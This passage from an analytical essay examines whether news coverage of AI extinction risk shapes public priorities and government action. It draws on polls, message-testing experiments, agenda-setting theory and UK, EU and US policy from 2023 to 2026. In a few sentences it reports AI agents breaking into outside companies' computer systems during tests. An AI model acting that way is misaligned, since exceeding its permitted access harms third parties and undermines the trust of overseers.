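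A burst of AI stories in one September might have no lasting effect on the public agenda, while two years of steady coverage might change it a lot. In the experiments by King, Schneer and White, the extra discussion caused by a few articles was gone within a week. In Texas, concern about crime took two years to build. The polls of 2026 are some evidence against the idea that alarming headlines quickly make AI a top public priority, but much weaker evidence against agenda-setting itself. If AI stayed near the top of the news through 2027 and Gallup's figure still did not move, that would be serious evidence against the theory.

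### What the stories do to people who read them

Polls can't isolate the effect of coverage, so some researchers have shown people news about AI and measured their response. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, did this in *AI X-risk in the News* (2023). Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction and rated their concern about AI. They then read or watched a news item on AI risk and answered the same questions again. Awareness and concern tended to increase.

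That result is hard to interpret. People who have just read an article about AI and extinction, and are then asked the same question about extinction again, can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear. They may also repeat the last thing they read. Neither would mean that the article had changed what they will worry about next month. The questions were also about causes of extinction, so a large increase would not show whether anyone now ranked AI above the cost of living as a concern.

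Critics such as Emily Bender have argued since 2023 that stories about extinction distract the public from harms that AI companies are causing now. Public attention is limited, they say, and the end of humanity is a more gripping subject than a biased hiring tool. In their view, the more people hear about extinction, the less they will care about discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, and the less pressure companies will feel over these harms. In agenda-setting terms, one attribute of AI gains salience at the expense of the others. This distraction argument is plausible on its face, since whole issues do compete in this way for places on the public agenda.

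Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

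These experiments are much stronger evidence than a before-and-after survey, because the groups differed only in which headlines they saw. They count heavily against the claim that extinction stories make readers worry less about other risks. But they measured concern, and a reader can be very concerned about both kinds of risk at once. Front pages and committee hearings have limited room, so extinction stories could still distract editors and legislators from other risks. The experiments also tested brief exposure to headlines, not months of it.

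Quinnipiac's September poll made people choose which concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to do harm while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing harm. The poll followed weeks of news about rogue agents, so the coverage had evidently not persuaded most people that AI agents were the main danger. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, though, we can't tell whether the share choosing AI agents had grown.

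### Would concrete harms work better?

Trippenbach and colleagues worry more that extinction messages fail to move people than that they distract them. The group includes staff from the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI risk, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, so their disagreement with the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement is about tactics.

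Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction has little effect on people. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid self-improvement by AI feels unrealistic. And they engage best with information they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult for an AI takeover because nothing like it has ever happened. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the publicity of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

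In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several things making life less secure rather than as a problem in its own right, and that campaigners should start from that view.

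To test this, the researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Each person saw each message about three times on average. A message scored well if people often chose it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

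Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well and scored about the same as one another. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health lower, and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six.

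The ranking is probably right for those messages at that time, but it isn't enough to support the whole argument. This method compares messages only with one another, so one theme has to finish last even if all six are persuasive. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written extinction message might likewise have raised the score for its theme.

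More importantly, nobody in the study signed a petition or called a representative. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme with the highest score may therefore produce less political action than one would expect from its score. The study also did not measure whether any message made people rank AI higher among the country's problems.

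The psychological explanation is less well supported than the ranking. If people shut out reminders of death, it is odd that 73% of Americans say they are concerned about human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with making the public care more about it. They explain that nuclear war was less abstract, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. That is a fair answer, but it supports only their third reason. The film's success is still evidence against the claim that reminders of death put audiences off.

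If the extinction message does poorly because AI takeover has no examples, events can change how well it works. By October 2026 Americans had read about AI agents that malfunctioned and broke into company systems. A message about losing control of AI could now refer to real incidents, which the messages of October 2025 mostly could not. Repeating the test would be cheap and would show whether extinction is a poor theme in itself or was only poor in 2025.

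## Has coverage put AI risk on government agendas?

Few Americans name AI as a top national problem, but governments have acted on AI risk. Since 2023 they have held summits, founded testing institutes and drafted laws. News coverage could have caused some of this without first changing the public agenda, because politicians follow the news too.

### How issues reach governments

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation of why governments take up some issues and ignore others. As Schiff (2023) explains in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, three processes run side by side. People come to see a condition as a problem that government should solve, often because of a dramatic event or a worrying statistic. Specialists develop proposals and drop those that are impractical or conflict with widely held values. Meanwhile, elections, interest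 groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. An issue reaches the agenda when a problem, a ready proposal and political will come together. Kingdon called this brief opportunity a policy window.

After interviewing Washington insiders, Kingdon concluded that the media mostly report what government is already doing and have little influence on its agenda. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether the media influence politicians. Almost half found a strong influence, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from what researchers counted as the political agenda. The strong effects came from studies of symbolic actions, such as speeches and press releases, while studies of laws and budgets found much weaker effects.

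Walgrave and Van Aelst expect politicians' quick responses to coverage to be mostly symbolic and substantial ones to take time. They suggest that coverage has more influence when an issue is new, when politicians can't observe it directly, and when the news is negative. AI risk meets all three conditions. But they also expect less influence when stories are full of uncertainty and offer no obvious solution, which describes most stories about extinction. They think politicians respond to the news mainly because they treat it as a guide to public opinion. A minister may therefore act on what seems to worry voters even if the coverage has not changed voters' priorities.

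To show that coverage led a government to act on AI risk, we would want evidence that the government acted after the coverage began, that it was not already planning to do what it did, and that officials gave the coverage, or public alarm about it, as a reason. Private records would be better evidence of their reasons than speeches, since politicians would rather appear to follow expert advice than react to the news. We would also need a comparison that suggests what the government would have done without the coverage, such as a similar country's response or the response to an earlier warning that got less attention.

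### Britain in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the 2023 extinction statement on Twitter almost immediately and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, his government announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. The announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions the experts' warning from the previous week.

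The timing is consistent with media influence, but Sunak's government was already working on AI. It had published a white paper on AI regulation in March, and in April it put £100 million into a taskforce. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* (2023), the government justified the taskforce mainly by economic growth and better public services, but it also promised that Britain would be a "global standard bearer for AI safety".

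Sunak had also heard about existential risk directly from the companies. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before all three signed the statement. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The coverage of 30 May therefore did not introduce Sunak to the subject, but earlier news could still have influenced him, since the March letter calling for a pause had already made headlines.

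Sunak's explanations changed over time. Just after the extinction statement, he told broadcasters that "people will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk" and that he wanted to reassure the public. This is very close to what Walgrave and Van Aelst describe, a politician responding to the alarm he expects the news to cause. In October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the statement and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

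In the same speech, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, but said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The tweet and the reassurance were quick and symbolic. The institute was a substantial measure, but it came five months later and grew out of the taskforce, which he had set up before the extinction statement. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the November summit at Bletchley Park also produced an agreement on government testing of AI models and plans for an international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

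The extinction statement made news in many countries, but only Britain responded by calling a summit, so something particular to Britain must also have mattered. Sunak wanted the country to lead on AI after leaving the European Union, and people in Downing Street had worried about the technology for years. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, a former Downing Street adviser recalls talking often with AI researchers, some of whom were frightened by what they were building, and says those fears were the reason for the summit. The coverage may well have affected when Sunak announced the summit and how he presented it, but there is little evidence that it gave him the idea.

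### Brussels and Washington

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the extinction statement in her annual policy speech on 13 September 2023. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that she recalled the warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then called for a global panel on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Sunak proposed a panel on the same model six weeks later.

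Von der Leyen's speech came three and a half months after the extinction statement, a long time for a reaction to headlines. She had also attended the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May, where leaders called for "guardrails" on advanced AI, according to Verdict's timeline. The Commission had proposed the EU's main measure, the AI Act, in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and negotiations were well advanced by the time of her speech. In the speech, she urged its swift adoption, according to Table.Media's *AI: Von der Leyen wants global commission* (2023). The extinction statement gave her a good argument for the panel, but neither it nor the coverage can explain why the EU began to regulate AI.

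US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and threats to national security, but not extinction. This list is closer to the mix of risks in ordinary AI news than to the May statement, though it also matches earlier White House work, such as the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" published in October 2022, before ChatGPT.

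Company leaders also met senior officials at the White House on 4 May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for regulation. Senators and witnesses at that hearing discussed licences for AI and a new federal regulator, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). In July seven companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments. These events make it hard to credit the order to coverage of the extinction statement. American and British priorities also differed. ITPro Today reported that Sunak concentrated on doomsday scenarios and that the summit exposed his differences with the White House.

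President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and signed his own within a week. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), from the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, describes a shift from oversight to deregulation and innovation. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, likewise found Congress much less fearful of AI in 2025 than two years before. This reversal fits Kingdon's model well, because the proposals and warnings still existed but the people in office had changed.

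### What research on AI policy has found

Famous people were already warning about AI in the late 2010s, which makes that period a useful comparison with 2023. To see what had influenced American policy, Schiff read 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government listed as key AI strategy documents, about 2,300 pages in total. He recorded which events they mentioned, including technical advances, military rivalry and AI's victories at games, as well as scandals, disasters and protests. Only 10 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, and nearly 96% of the events belonged to the more traditional categories of technology policy. The documents hardly mentioned Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings, although the press had covered them widely.

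Schiff did all the sorting himself, and most of the documents came from executive agencies, whose staff may not mention a headline that influenced them. Even so, official strategies from the earlier period showed almost no sign of the coverage of alarming warnings, whereas in 2023 a prime minister responded to such a warning within days. By then people were using ChatGPT, company leaders had signed the warning, and there was far more coverage of AI. Because all three changed at about the same time, the comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage.

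In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) looked for public and media influence on Congress by estimating how much more its members posted about AI in weeks when the public or the *New York Times* paid unusual attention to it (one standard deviation more than normal). He used 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019.

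| Subject | Change in Congress's posts with more public posts | Change in Congress's posts with more *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | +13.1% |
| Innovation and the economy | +20.2% | +18.0% |
| Ethics and social harms | +13.1% (not significant) | +13.6% (not significant) |
| International competition | +3.7% (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |

Members of Congress together averaged only 6.7 posts about AI a week, so the 13.1% rise associated with the newspaper amounts to less than one extra post. Congress also seemed to influence the newspaper, which published 8.5% more articles in weeks when members posted more. Schiff also ran a model that included all three groups and tested whether one week's attention predicted attention in later weeks. In that model, the public's influence remained, but the newspaper's became uncertain.

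These results modestly support the idea that news influences what politicians post, but posting is a symbolic action that commits them to nothing. The results don't establish cause, since outside events could have driven all three groups, as Schiff cautions. People who post with the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public. Many probably work in technology, so some of what looks like public influence may come from a small, well-informed group.

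An experiment reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives firmer evidence about what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message either told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. The messages also stressed either ethics or technological competition. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

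*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the academic paper on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the plain description. Stories were thus at least as effective as expert information, even on a technical subject. Messages about ethics did as well as those about competition, which differs from the Twitter results. Clicking a link is a much smaller commitment than sponsoring a bill. Because the emails went straight to the offices, the experiment shows that advocates can get legislators' attention without news coverage.

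### The letter, the accord and the bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House still wanted light regulation. Its framework called for "minimally burdensome" federal rules that would override state laws, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government had therefore begun to intervene before the summer's warnings.

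On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Over the following weeks, several companies disclosed that their AI systems had entered outside companies' computers during tests. The surge in extinction stories came in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and the heads of other leading laboratories backed him. On 29 September AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

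Insiders and events came before the surge in coverage, and the accord came at its height. The coverage may have hurried the signing or made it more attractive to the White House. But rival companies usually need time to agree on a text, so the talks may have begun before September. We could learn more from their start date than from any count of headlines. The accord was largely symbolic when the companies signed it but has since become more concrete. On 3 December the White House said that six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

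By early December members of Congress had also made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as models did in the test incidents. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei proposed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The similarity doesn't prove that anyone copied Amodei, but the draft has more in common with particular incidents and insiders' proposals than with general alarm about extinction.

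Some politicians say that events influenced them. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the safety limits on the company's models. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsored another of the three December proposals, said that recent weeks had made the need for rules on military AI even clearer. The Hill reported that his staff consulted industry leaders and experts on a bill. Most legislators probably learned of that dispute, and of the test incidents, from the news. Coverage can therefore be necessary for an event to affect politics, even when journalists did not create the issue.

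### Do governments wait for the public?

A rival view is that governments act on warnings from experts and company leaders without waiting for the public to rank an issue highly. A spring 2026 survey of senior congressional staff supports this. Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterms. Only 6% included AI and data centres (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% included inflation and the cost of living, and even energy got 14%.

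The survey measured what staff thought voters cared about, not what staff cared about themselves, and it came before the surge in September. But AI was still at 1% in Gallup's open question that month. Members of Congress went on to propose major bills anyway, so they evidently did not need AI to be near the top of the public agenda first. The autumn was also a poor time for news to change what candidates talked about. Walgrave and Van Aelst found that media influence on politicians is weak during election campaigns, when parties work hard to set the agenda themselves.

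Elite warnings can't be the whole explanation either. Warnings from Hawking and Musk had little visible effect on US federal strategy before 2020, and the government turned towards deregulation in 2025 while Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were still warning about extinction. Warnings seem to work when they reach politicians who are already inclined to act. Such politicians may be getting harder to find in the United States. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how early AI policymaking looked bipartisan, but opportunities for bipartisan work shrank as lobbying grew and the parties began to claim the issue.

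Private warnings and press coverage can also work together. The company heads already had Sunak's attention in Downing Street, but they still went on to sign a public statement. Once the story was in the news, he had to tell the country what he was doing about the risk.
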